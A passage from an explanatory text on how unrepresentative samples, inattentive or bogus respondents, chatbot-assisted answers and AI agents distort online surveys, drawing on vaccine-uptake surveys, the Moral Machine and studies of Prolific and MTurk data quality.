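COVID-19 vaccination is one of the few subjects on which researchers could check very large surveys against an official count. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with the number of first doses recorded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

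| Survey | Whom it invited | Responses | Share of those invited who took part | Error in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Active Facebook users, chosen at random | About 250,000 a week | 1% | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Households with a known phone number or email address, chosen at random | About 75,000 a wave | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | Members of a panel recruited by post from random addresses | About 1,000 a wave | 50% | 4.2 points |

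In April 2021 the effective sample size of the Facebook survey was below 10. A random sample of nine people has a standard error of about 17 percentage points when opinion is evenly split. The Facebook survey's confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and did not contain the official figure. The Axios-Ipsos intervals were much wider and contained it in 10 of 11 waves.

Both of the larger surveys began with a random draw, unlike the Moral Machine, which relied on volunteers. But who could be reached and who responded still affected the samples. About a fifth of American households had no phone number or email address on the Census Bureau's list, and more than nine in ten of the people invited did not respond. Ipsos, by contrast, gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none. These people made up 1% of one wave in March (21 respondents), but leaving them out would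 have raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point.

Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that question wording may account for part of the gap. Axios-Ipsos asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have" among the options, while the other surveys asked respondents directly about their own vaccination. The CDC's own count was also imperfect, though the main result held when they assumed that it was off by 5% or 10%. They also report that two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys missed the official rate, so a smaller sample did not guarantee accuracy. The evidence is strong that size did not make the two largest surveys accurate. It is weaker on which feature of the Axios-Ipsos survey made it better, because the surveys differed in many ways.

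### When an average effect is more robust than a percentage

A skewed sample biases an average effect only to the extent that participants respond to the feature differently from everyone else. If *f* is the share of the population that takes part, the bias equals (1 − *f*) times the difference in average effect between participants and everyone else.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that making a pedestrian female raises the probability of being spared by 0.10 among men and 0.16 among women. That gap of 0.06 is about what Awad and colleagues found between men and women in the preference for sparing female characters. The average effect is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.118 in a sample that is 70% male, and 0.131 in a population that is 49% male, so the sample's estimate is only 0.013 too low. If 40% of men and 60% of women approved of some rule, approval would be 46% in the same sample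 and 50.2% in the population, an error more than three times as large.

This robustness depends on an assumption about people the researcher has not observed. The Moral Machine's 2.3 million respondents are such a small fraction of the world's adults that 1 − *f* is practically 1, so the error is almost as large as the difference between them and everyone else. If the effect of age is 0.49 among the volunteers and 0.30 among everyone else, the true worldwide figure is 0.30. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. It would be wrong only if everyone else favoured the old on average, which is hard to believe because the laboratory studies in Germany also found a preference for children.

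A difference between two percentages can also mislead. The Facebook survey's error was only a few percentage points in January 2021 but had reached 17 by May, so the survey greatly exaggerated how fast vaccination was spreading. The team behind it had advised users to treat single percentages with caution and focus on comparisons over time and between places. Bradley and colleagues point out that the error could grow even if people's habits of answering surveys never changed. Early on, vaccination depended mostly on who was eligible. Later it depended more on people's own choices, and the people who chose to get vaccinated may also have been those inclined to answer surveys.

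A randomised experiment avoids part of this problem because the same kinds of people see both versions of a dilemma at the same time. People who visit the Moral Machine because they like computer games may still weigh children's lives as others do, but those who visit because they believe in saving as many people as possible probably react more strongly to the size of the groups, in which case the AMCE for numbers is too high.

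### Reweighting the sample

Researchers can correct for differences they have measured. In post-stratification, they divide the sample and the population into cells, such as women aged 25 to 34 with a degree, and weight each cell by its share of the population. In the invented example, each man receives a weight of 0.49 / 0.70 = 0.70 and each woman a weight of 0.51 / 0.30 = 1.70. The reweighted effect is 0.131, the same as the population figure.

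Unequal weights make an estimate less precise because a few people's answers count for a lot. The estimate's variance rises by a proportion equal to the squared ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. With the weights above, 1,000 respondents give about the same precision as 826 with equal weights. The Household Pulse survey needed much more uneven weights, which multiplied its variance by 4.4 to 4.8. Its 75,000 answers per wave had about as much random error as 16,000 equally weighted answers, not counting any remaining bias.

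Post-stratification also needs enough people in every cell. Two sexes, six age groups, four levels of education and 50 states make 2,400 cells, and a sample of 5,000 would leave many of them empty. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) addresses this with a statistical model that predicts the answer in each cell from its sex, age group, education and state, using data from all the other cells. The model then combines this prediction with the answers of any people in the cell. The researcher averages the cell estimates, weighting each by its share of the population.

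In a simple version of the model, the cell's own average gets a weight of *n* / (*n* + *k*), and the prediction gets the rest. Here *n* is the number of respondents in the cell, and *k* is the variance of answers within a cell divided by the variance of the cells' true averages around their predictions. If answers within a cell have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the cells' true averages typically lie 0.05 from their predictions, *k* is 0.25 / 0.0025 = 100. In a cell with 100 respondents, the cell's average and the prediction then get equal weight. The prediction gets about 95% of the weight in a cell with five respondents, and all of it in an empty cell.

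The best-known demonstration is *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015) by Wang, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman, which used answers from players on the Xbox games console before the 2012 US presidential election. The players were mostly young men, but after MRP the forecasts were in line with those of leading poll analysts. This is good evidence that a badly skewed sample can be useful, though an election is a favourable case because the model could use people's party and previous vote, which predict most of the differences in how people vote. No comparable question about a person's past is known to predict whom they think a self-driving car should spare.

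The vaccination surveys are less encouraging. The Facebook survey weighted on age and gender but not on education. People whose education stopped at high school made up 39% of American adults but only 21% of its weighted sample, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. Better weights might not have fixed the survey, since Household Pulse weighted on both education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May.

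Bradley and colleagues also reweighted a March wave of Axios-Ipsos using only the age and gender groups from the Facebook survey. This raised its error by one point, but the estimate was still only 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. With the same crude weights, the better-recruited sample was therefore more accurate. Neither of the large surveys recorded respondents' party or weighted on rural residence, although both traits are connected with vaccination. Bradley and colleagues suspect that these traits explain some of the remaining error, but they could not test this.

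Meng explains why reweighting rarely makes a volunteer sample as good as a random one. Weights remove selection bias completely only if they reflect each person's actual probability of taking part, which nobody knows for people who found a website by themselves. Approximate weights are still well worth using because they can reduce ρ substantially, and halving ρ quadruples the effective sample size. In the example of the 500,000 volunteers, that would be an increase from 80 to 320.

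### How well the Moral Machine's defence holds up

Most respondents who filled in the Moral Machine's optional survey were men, most were in their twenties or thirties, and most had attended college. Only about a fifth of respondents filled it in, so the make-up of the rest is uncertain. Awad and colleagues checked whether the people who took the survey had unusual preferences by calculating the nine AMCEs from all of the data, from each person's first complete session, and from the sessions of people who took the survey. The direction and order of the effects were the same each time. This is reassuring about differences among visitors to the site, but it can't show how visitors differ from the many people who never came.

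Awad and colleagues compared the Moral Machine site's American respondents with the American Community Survey, a large official survey of US households, and found that the site had too many men and young people. They then used post-stratification to match the official figures on gender, age, income and education. Every effect kept its direction and order except the preference for pedestrians over passengers.

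The larger effects are stable, as one would expect if demographic traits have little influence on them. In the Moral Machine data, none of the six traits the survey recorded changed any preference by as much as 0.1, so even a big change in the mix of respondents would move the results only slightly. The overall preference for the young is 0.49, so having too many young men in the sample is not a serious worry in itself.

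The exception, the preference for pedestrians over passengers, is the second smallest of the nine effects, so a small bias could change its rank or its sign. It is also the subject of Bonnefon and colleagues' social dilemma and the preference on which a carmaker faces the most direct conflict of interest. A designer could not safely rely on this sample to learn whether the public would put pedestrians before passengers.

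Awad and colleagues could adjust only for traits in both datasets. The Moral Machine collected data on religion and politics, but the official survey had no matching figures. Leaving out religion matters because it had one of the strongest associations with people's choices. People who were one standard deviation more religious had a 0.09 stronger preference for sparing humans over pets, while men and women differed by 0.06 in their preference for sparing female characters. If the American volunteers were less religious than other Americans of the same age, sex, income and education, the reweighted preference for humans is still too low.

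Neither dataset recorded interest in driverless technology, time spent online, or a taste for moral puzzles. Suppose that, in every demographic group, people interested in the technology favour the young by 0.50 and everyone else by 0.30. If 80% of the site's visitors in each group are interested, but only 20% of the public, the site's figure is 0.46 and the public's is 0.34. Reweighting by age, sex, income and education would leave the site's figure at 0.46, because interested people are equally over-represented in every group, and the unchanged result would seem to confirm the original figure. People who find it repugnant to choose between lives can also close the page, and weighting cannot recover the views of a group that left no answers.

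Awad and colleagues also defend their data by citing a correlation between how far countries are from the United States culturally and how far they are from it in Moral Machine preferences. But a bias that is the same in every country would not affect this correlation. If selection raised the AMCE for age by 0.15 everywhere, the distances between countries would not change, and neither would the correlation.

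By May 2021, the two large vaccination surveys ranked the 50 states in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.74 with the CDC's figures, but they overestimated uptake in the average state by at least 16 and 9 points. In March, their rankings had also been poor, with correlations of only 0.31 and 0.26. Agreement with an outside ranking is therefore a reason to trust comparisons between places, but it is very little evidence that the level in any one place is right.

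Awad and colleagues add that their sample is arguably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people likely to use driverless cars first. That makes it reasonable for a company that wants to know what its early customers think, but not much help to a regulator, because the pedestrians in front of those cars will include many people who would never buy one or visit the website.

### The AI values of the public, crowdworkers and practitioners

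Asking different samples the same questions shows directly how much the sample matters. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) did this with three groups in the United States in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*. The survey company Qualtrics recruited 743 people to match the census on gender, age, race, region and household income. Another 755 were crowdworkers from the platform Clickworker, who received $2.80 for a survey that typically took eight minutes. The other 175 were AI practitioners, most of whom answered an open call on Twitter.

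Jakesch and colleagues describe the Qualtrics group as representative, but it was matched on only those five traits. They also dropped everyone who failed more than one check of attention and understanding. This removed 31% of the Qualtrics group and about 20% of each of the others, leaving 516 people in the Qualtrics group and 607 and 140 in the other two. Qualtrics had matched the original 743 people to the census, so the remaining 516 may not match it as closely.

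Participants first picked the five values they considered most important for AI systems from a list of 12. In the census-matched group, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers made similar choices, although fewer picked accountability. The practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often.

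Participants then rated how important seven of the values were in particular systems, such as one that screens loan applications for a bank. The baseline rating for accountability was 0.82, for a white man in the census-matched group rating the bank's system. Other things being equal, crowdworkers' ratings were 0.05 lower and practitioners' were 0.10 lower. Changing the system from loan screening to film recommendations lowered the rating by 0.18. The system's purpose therefore affected the rating more than the participant group did, so a study with a perfect sample but only one scenario could mislead a designer more than a study of crowdworkers that covered several.

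The three groups also agreed on several conflicts between values. Most people in each group put safety before autonomy and before transparency. The groups differed significantly on only one of the five conflicts, fairness against performance. The census-matched group was almost evenly split, and practitioners leaned more towards fairness. The result for crowdworkers is unclear because the written summary describes them as less likely to prioritise performance, but the regression coefficient indicates the opposite.

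Jakesch and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers largely share the priorities of the wider public, which is useful for designers who can't afford a better sample. The evidence supports this for the broad ranking of values but is weaker for exact ratings, because crowdworkers rated four of the seven values significantly lower. Both groups also consisted of people who were online and willing to fill in a survey, so their agreement isn't evidence about people who are offline or unwilling to take part.

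Comparing practitioners with the public gives a rare estimate of how much demographic traits explain differences in ratings. Women made up 40% of the practitioners and 52% of the census-matched group, while black respondents made up 2.2% of the practitioners and 15% of the census-matched group. Both women and black respondents tended to rate the values as more important, but their smaller share among practitioners explained only about 15% of the gap between practitioners' ratings and the public's. Practitioners were also twice as likely to call themselves liberal (52% against 26%), which explained about 27% of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness. Reweighting a survey of practitioners alone to match the country's gender and racial makeup would therefore have left most of the error in place.

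*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment on 11 ethical principles with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Overall, participants gave the most weight to privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency, and the least to sustainability and solidarity. Preferences varied by country and by whether the system was medical, financial or educational. Fairness ranked higher than it did among the American public in Jakesch and colleagues' survey. The samples may not be the cause, because the two studies used different lists of values (performance, for instance, was not one of the 11 principles).

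Carroll and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by their patterns of choice. The largest group, with 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility, and Carroll and colleagues call it ethically disengaged. Such people seem especially unlikely to visit a website about AI ethics for fun. If they were half as likely as others to take part, their share of a volunteer sample would fall from 47% to 31%, and a designer would conclude that 69% of the public held definite views on the principles, rather than 53%.

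## Whether the answers are attentive and human

A sample can match the population on every measured trait and still give a designer misleading results, because some participants click without reading, lie about who they are, or hand the questions to a chatbot. The main problems are inattention, dishonest or repeat participation, familiarity with common tasks, dropout that differs between versions of an experiment, and AI involvement. They distort results in different ways, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix the others.

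### Inattention

Suppose 10% of participants answer at random and everyone else answers sincerely. In a dilemma between sparing a young pedestrian and an old one, the random responders spare each equally often, so age has no effect on their choices. If age has an effect of 0.40 among attentive participants, the estimate for the whole sample will be 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36, which has the right direction but is a tenth too small. The researcher also needs about 23% more answers to keep the same power, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

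Percentages can be much further off, especially for rare views. If 10% of respondents answer a yes/no question at random, about half of them will say "yes". A view that 50% of people hold still comes out at 50%, and one that 80% hold comes out at 77%. But one that only 2% hold comes out at 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%. Almost three quarters of its apparent supporters answered at random, so a designer who then studied this minority would mostly be studying people who hadn't read the question.

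The error in a percentage is *c* × (*r* − *p*), where *c* is the share of careless or false respondents, *r* is how often they say yes, and *p* is the true share of yes answers among everyone else. A *c* of 10% is realistic. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that Justin Sulik, Cuskley's co-author, expects 5% to 10% of online data to be junk, depending on the platform.

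Random clicking weakens every preference in a conjoint experiment by the same proportion. If 10% of the Moral Machine's answers were random, the AMCE for age among attentive visitors would be 0.54 instead of 0.49, but the order of the nine preferences would stay the same. Random clicking can, however, create false differences between countries. If 5% of visitors click at random in one country and 25% in another, a true effect of 0.50 in both would appear as 0.475 and 0.375. Random clicking is unlikely to be the main reason for the Moral Machine's clusters of countries, because it would have weakened all the preferences together, whereas the preference for people who cross legally hardly differed between clusters.

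Inattentive people don't always answer at random, however. Many pick an option near the top of the list. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, measured this for the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, in an online survey of 11,114 American adults. Across 13 questions whose answers appeared in varying order, coming first gave an answer an average advantage of 7 percentage points. Randomising the order spreads this advantage evenly over the options. In Sui's survey, the hybrid design always came last, so inattention probably lowered its share, if it had any effect.

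Researchers can reduce inattention by making a study shorter, clearer and better paid. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) cites evidence that people become less careful as a survey goes on, and that MTurk workers gave better data for higher pay. It also cites a finding that quality drops when people spend less than a second per question. Attention checks, questions with a known right answer, are less dependable. When one study asked people to respond to the statement "All my friends are aliens", a participant replied that everyone is an alien if there is life elsewhere. A strict researcher would have excluded this participant, who was plainly paying attention.

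### False answers and repeat participation

Some people understand the question and answer falsely anyway, usually to qualify for paid surveys and finish them quickly. Pollsters call them bogus respondents. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) looked for them in more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. They counted as bogus anyone who took the survey more than once, reported living outside the United States, repeatedly gave irrelevant written answers, or approved of everything. These respondents accounted for 4% to 7% of interviews in the four sources that anyone could join, and 1% in the two panels that recruited people by post from randomly chosen addresses.

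The respondents whom Kennedy and colleagues flagged tended to give agreeable answers rather than random ones. Among them, 78% approved of President Trump's performance and 84% approved of Obamacare. Asked what they wanted elected leaders in Washington to get done, some pasted in passages from biographies of George Washington. If such respondents make up 7% of a sample (*c*) and 84% of them approve (*r*), a policy that half of the public supports appears to have 52.4% support. The error is small, but always in the same direction. A designer is more likely to get this error by asking "Would you approve of a car that does this?" than by making people choose between two outcomes, because neither outcome is the agreeable answer.

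False answers distort results most when a survey measures a rare view in a group that false respondents often claim to belong to. In December 2023, an opt-in poll, whose respondents sign themselves up, reported that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) repeated the question word for word in a probability sample and found 3%, the same as in every other age group. For false answers alone to explain the gap, about 36% of the respondents who claimed to be under 30 would have to have answered at random, or about 18% to have said yes to everything. Either is possible, since in an earlier opt-in survey 12% of respondents under 30 said that they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those who identified as Hispanic.

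Standard checks miss most bogus respondents. In Kennedy and colleagues' data, 84% of them passed a question that told them which answer to choose, and 87% passed a check for answering too fast. Mercer therefore tested three other methods. The first used trap questions, such as whether respondents had visited the International Space Station (10% said yes) or used a made-up social network called Fizzypress (6%). The second was automated prescreening by CloudResearch, which checks short test answers and device data. The third was to ask for a name and address and keep only people who appeared in a national voter file.

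| Screening method | Respondents removed | Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Average advantage of the first option | Reported 2024 presidential vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7% | 7 points | Tie |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points | Harris ahead by 3 |
| Automated prescreening | 48% | 2% | 4 points | Harris ahead by 6 |
| Voter file | 64% | 12% | 9 points | Harris ahead by 7 |

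Trap questions did about as well as prescreening on these measures while removing far fewer people, though prescreening left a higher share of relevant written answers (80% compared with 74%). Using the voter file made the data worse because honest people were more likely to withhold their addresses. Only 3% of those who declined to give contact details said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed.

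The last column of the table shows that every method of removing false respondents made the estimate of the vote less accurate, since Trump won by about 2 points. Harris's supporters were over-represented among the sincere respondents, and the false respondents had offset this ordinary selection bias. People who gave problematic written answers favoured Trump by 29 points. Mercer suspects that many of them name whoever won, since similar respondents in an earlier study claimed to have voted for Biden in 2020. A poll can thus be nearly right because two errors cancel, and a researcher who corrects one has to be ready to deal with the other. Surveys of the values people want in machines have no official count to check against, so either error would go unnoticed.

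Repeat participation is a separate problem, because even a sincere person distorts a result by answering many times. Suppose one person gives 100 of a survey's 1,000 responses, always with the same answer, and 900 other people respond once each. The effective sample size is one divided by the sum of each person's squared share of the responses, or 1 / (0.1² + 900 × 0.001²). That is about 92, less than a tenth of the number of responses.

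On paid sites, people who take a study more than once are more often doing it for the money. Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, traced many MTurk accounts with a history of poor data to people in India. When shown objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, 96% of these respondents gave the Indian name. He also found people buying and selling worker accounts on Facebook, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Verifying identities, checking for shared internet addresses, and keeping a record of who has taken earlier versions of the study all reduce the problem.

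### Familiarity with common tasks

People who take surveys for pay may have seen the same dilemma many times before. The best recent indication of how practised they can be is *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the records of 408 Prolific workers. The records contained 712,930 tasks from a little over three years, or about 1,747 per worker. These workers were a selected, experienced group, but ordinary samples also over-represent experienced workers. When Sehgal and colleagues opened a survey to any available worker in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were under-represented in all three countries compared with the site's active members.

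Someone who has already judged twenty trolley problems may repeat the same answer without weighing the new details, which would make a feature such as age seem less important than it is. They may also guess which feature the researcher is testing and try to be helpful, which would exaggerate its effect. It is therefore hard to predict which way the results will be distorted, and researchers can't tell from the answers alone.

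Researchers often make the problem of experienced participants worse when they try to keep out careless ones. Douglas and colleagues, for instance, used a common filter on the platforms that allowed it, admitting only people with at least 100 completed surveys and an approval rate of at least 95%. They cite evidence in favor of such filters, which is that people who joined MTurk during the COVID-19 pandemic had less experience and also gave less thoughtful answers. Researchers can compromise by writing unfamiliar scenarios, excluding people who took part in related studies, and asking the rest whether they have seen something similar. They can then easily compare newcomers with experienced participants. In the Moral Machine, people's preferences barely changed over the 13 dilemmas of a session, but a session is too short to show whether they would change over 1,747 tasks.

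### Dropout that differs between conditions

Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start of an experiment. If one version then leads certain people to drop out, the groups that finish are no longer comparable, and the experiment loses internal validity.

In an invented example, 1,000 people read a dilemma about whether a car should swerve, and another 1,000 read it with a photograph of the child who may die. Half of each group are squeamish. With or without the photograph, 30% of the squeamish people and 70% of the others approve of swerving. Everyone finishes the text version, where approval is 50%. In the photograph version, 200 of the 500 squeamish people close the page. That leaves 300 × 0.30 + 500 × 0.70 = 440 people who approve out of 800, or 55%. The photograph seems to raise approval by 5 points, although it changed nobody's mind. If 200 squeamish people had also left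 the text version, approval would have been 55% in both, which is too high, but the measured effect of the photograph would correctly have been zero.

A researcher can warn everyone about the photograph before assigning them to a version, so that people who dislike the idea leave before the experiment starts. If people leave afterwards, the researcher can at least calculate the lowest and highest possible approval. With 200 of 1,000 answers missing, true approval in the photograph version lies between 44% (if all the missing people disapproved) and 64% (if they all approved).

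These precautions depend on knowing how many people left. Douglas and colleagues recorded partial responses from 17.9% of their student participants but no dropout on any of the four paid platforms, where only people who submitted the survey were paid. Some paid participants may still have opened the survey and quit. Prolific's records include tasks that workers started and then returned or let time out, so a researcher who looks only at submitted answers may see no dropout. The Moral Machine is less vulnerable to dropout than a study that assigns each person to one version throughout, because each dilemma varies separately and leaving after the fifth can't affect the first five.

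### Answers with a chatbot's help

Answers from a chatbot usually aren't random, so in the formula for errors in percentages, *r* becomes the rate at which the chatbot says yes, which may be close to 0% or 100%. If 5% of respondents ask a chatbot whether a car should consider age, and it always says no, support falls from 50% to 47.5%. The effect of a feature shrinks if the chatbot ignores the feature and grows if it reacts more strongly than people do. Sehgal and colleagues cite two simulations with opposite results. One reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations with 10% of answers assisted, while the other inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points with 4.4% assisted. This matters particularly to designers of AI systems, who could end up training a new system on the opinions of an older one.

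Estimates of how often participants use AI to answer range from about 1% to over 80%. The lowest, from Sehgal and colleagues, rests on the most direct evidence. They collected donated chat histories from 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the times of the messages to the times of the workers' Prolific tasks. They then used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of what each task required. It had in 7,100 tasks, or 1.00%, with no detectable increase between December 2022 and February 2026.

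The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the workers, made 64.1% of the assisted submissions. They averaged about 217 each, compared with fewer than seven for the other workers. Excluding these 21 would have reduced the rate to 0.40%.

Of the assisted submissions, 55.1% included help with a subjective or personal response, such as an attitude or preference, which is a concern for anyone who studies values. Help with ratings, multiple-choice questions or other fixed-form answers appeared in 52.6%, so a designer can't assume that people consult a chatbot only when they have to write a paragraph. Help with subjective responses occurred in about 0.55% of all submissions, but the rate could be higher in studies that asked for opinions, since many tasks presumably did not.

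Selection bias could also affect the 1% figure. Of 2,884 eligible people, 767 donated their ChatGPT histories, and 425 of these later shared their Prolific records. Heavy users of AI assistance had the most to hide and may have stayed away. Doubling the number of the heaviest users would raise the rate to about 1.5%, so this alone wouldn't overturn the result. The data also covered only ChatGPT, although 76.5% of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. But about 37% of Prolific workers use ChatGPT less than weekly or not at all, and they probably ask it for help less often. The true rate could be higher or lower, but only a very large error would bring it near the more alarming estimates.

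In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who both copied survey text and pasted in something from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per written question, or who admitted to using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 19%. In a longer version of the survey, they flagged one of 50, and none when the instructions asked people not to use AI.

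Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) write in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* that up to 45% of submissions on Prolific contained responses evidently produced with a chatbot. But in their case study, the 45% is the share of pilot participants who copied or pasted anything on a page with one written question. People copy and paste for many reasons, so the figure is at best an upper limit. In the main study, which blocked pasting and used several other protections, 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste.

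The estimate by Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* falls in between. They compared recorded keystrokes with the length of written answers in three Prolific studies with 928 participants, and concluded that about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed. They estimate that undetected cheating at this level shrinks effects by 10% and increases the required sample by up to 30%, which is close to the impact of random answering.

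| Study | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions with help from ChatGPT | 1.00% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever had such help | 68.4% |
| Rilla and colleagues, main study | Participants who tried to copy or paste | 4.7% |
| Xu and Malkin, Prolific | Participants flagged by pasting or their own admission | 8% |
| Asher and colleagues | Participants whose keystrokes didn't match their text | About 9% |
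| Rilla and colleagues, pilot | Participants who copied or pasted anything on one page | 45% |
| Xu and Malkin, MTurk | Participants flagged by pasting or their own admission | 83.7% |

The estimates disagree mostly because some count workers and others count submissions. A worker who gets help with one task in a hundred has very probably done so at least once by the thousandth, so 68.4% of workers is compatible with 1% of submissions. The type of task matters too. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, reports that the use of language models approaches one third in text-heavy crowd work, whereas Sehgal and colleagues averaged over every kind of study their workers took. The MTurk figure mostly reflects conditions on that platform, where 40.8% of Xu and Malkin's participants also had closely related internet addresses. The 1% estimate is the most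 relevant for a click-through study of moral dilemmas on a well-run panel, but 5% to 10% is a safer assumption for a study that asks people to explain their choices.

Xu and Malkin also compared the opinions of suspected chatbot users with everyone else's. The suspected users were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less keen on strict rules for the data. Including them in a privacy study would have understated how much the public objects. It isn't clear that chatbots caused the difference, though. Of the 46 suspected users, 41 were on MTurk, and they also did worse on a simple comprehension question that chatbots answer easily. Many may have used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest.

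Unusually fast completion is an unreliable sign of chatbot use. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers and 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Nearly two thirds of those 44 named fast completion as a sign. Yet the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots took longer than the others, a median of about ten minutes against six, although the difference was not statistically significant. Sehgal and colleagues likewise found that longer tasks were more likely to involve assistance.

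Blocking copy and paste can also make responses worse. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, suspected AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were irrelevant or just "yes" or "no". If participants consent, researchers can instead record keystrokes, which identifies pasted text without provoking such responses. This doesn't help with multiple-choice answers, for which Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms track each worker's behaviour across many studies. Workers currently risk very little. Researchers paid the worker in all 60 cases where the instructions had clearly prohibited AI and the researcher made a decision about payment.

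### Studies completed by software

An AI agent can also complete a whole study without a human answering. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI agent had passed the standard quality checks in a survey, and he warned of an existential threat to online survey research. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that showing what an agent can do doesn't show how many agents are taking surveys. They distinguish a person who gets help with answers, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that operates inside a managed panel by itself. The last would need an account with a believable history and have to avoid detection across many studies, and Westwood did not test whether an agent could do this.

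The argument is sound, but it shows only that Westwood's result left prevalence unknown. It also comes from interested parties, since one author works for Prolific and Rothschild used to advise the company. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply.

In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 conditions on 10 platforms and ran an automated check for AI agents. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% everywhere else. The flagged respondents gave inconsistent, low-quality answers, whereas real AI agents that the team tested on the survey did better than humans on nearly every measure. Gordon and colleagues conclude that most of the flagged respondents were conventional scripted bots.

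Prolific has a stake in these results. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the company paid for the study, built the detection tool and employs two of the authors, and a third used to advise it. Phelim Bradley, its chief executive, calls the study the work of "our research team". Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate and points out that outsiders can't verify the findings because Prolific hasn't given them the tool. Rothschild and colleagues make the same complaint about Westwood, who withheld his code.

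In testing, the tool identified all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and wrongly flagged none of the 124 that humans had completed. That is impressive, but with samples this small the true rate of either mistake could still be over 2%. The rates of 1% or less on most platforms are therefore consistent with no agents, or with a small number that the tool missed, particularly if these differed from the five kinds used in the test.

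Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed their tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If every agent fails such a test and online participants are as careful as those in person, a failure rate of 6% implies that about 3.7% of respondents were agents. But people are probably less careful at home than with a researcher in the room, so some of those who failed were probably careless humans. Both studies found MTurk by far the worst, and it has since closed. On other platforms, the two studies suggest that the share of agents ranges from almost none to several percent. These estimates may soon be out of date, since Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting a couple of months ahead.

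### Which source gives the best answers

Differences between the humans on each platform appear to affect data quality more than AI use does. Gordon and colleagues found that panels which recruit and manage their own members gave better data than platforms that mix their own members with outside ones, and that marketplaces, which pass on respondents from many suppliers, gave the worst. The gap was several times larger than any effect of AI agents or chatbot assistance. Panels with their own members charged more per response but cost the least per response of acceptable quality.

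This ranking favours Prolific, but a study by Douglas and colleagues, who had no ties to any platform, supports part of it. The study compared 2,729 participants from five sources on attention checks, memory for earlier material, following instructions and several other measures. Participants from Prolific and CloudResearch did better than those from MTurk, Qualtrics and a pool of undergraduates. A high-quality respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on MTurk and $8.17 through Qualtrics. Participants on the first three each received 96 cents, so after the platforms' fees the figures imply that about two thirds of Prolific's respondents met the standard, compared with about a quarter of MTurk's.

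MTurk did badly even though Douglas and colleagues admitted only workers with high approval ratings. *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* gives a likely reason. Universities expect researchers to pay everyone who completes a study, however poor the data, so careless workers and bots could keep a good rating. Sehgal and colleagues found that 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions on Prolific were approved, which suggests that ratings there also filter poorly and that Prolific's advantage comes from its other checks.

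The students cost nothing, but they took the longest to recruit and were less attentive than the best of the paid panels. So although psychology has traditionally relied on students, they aren't a standard of quality when they answer online. All of these comparisons concern the share of usable answers. They don't show whether people would give the same answers in a supervised laboratory, and an attentive panel can still be unlike the public.

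### Whether unpaid volunteers face the same incentives

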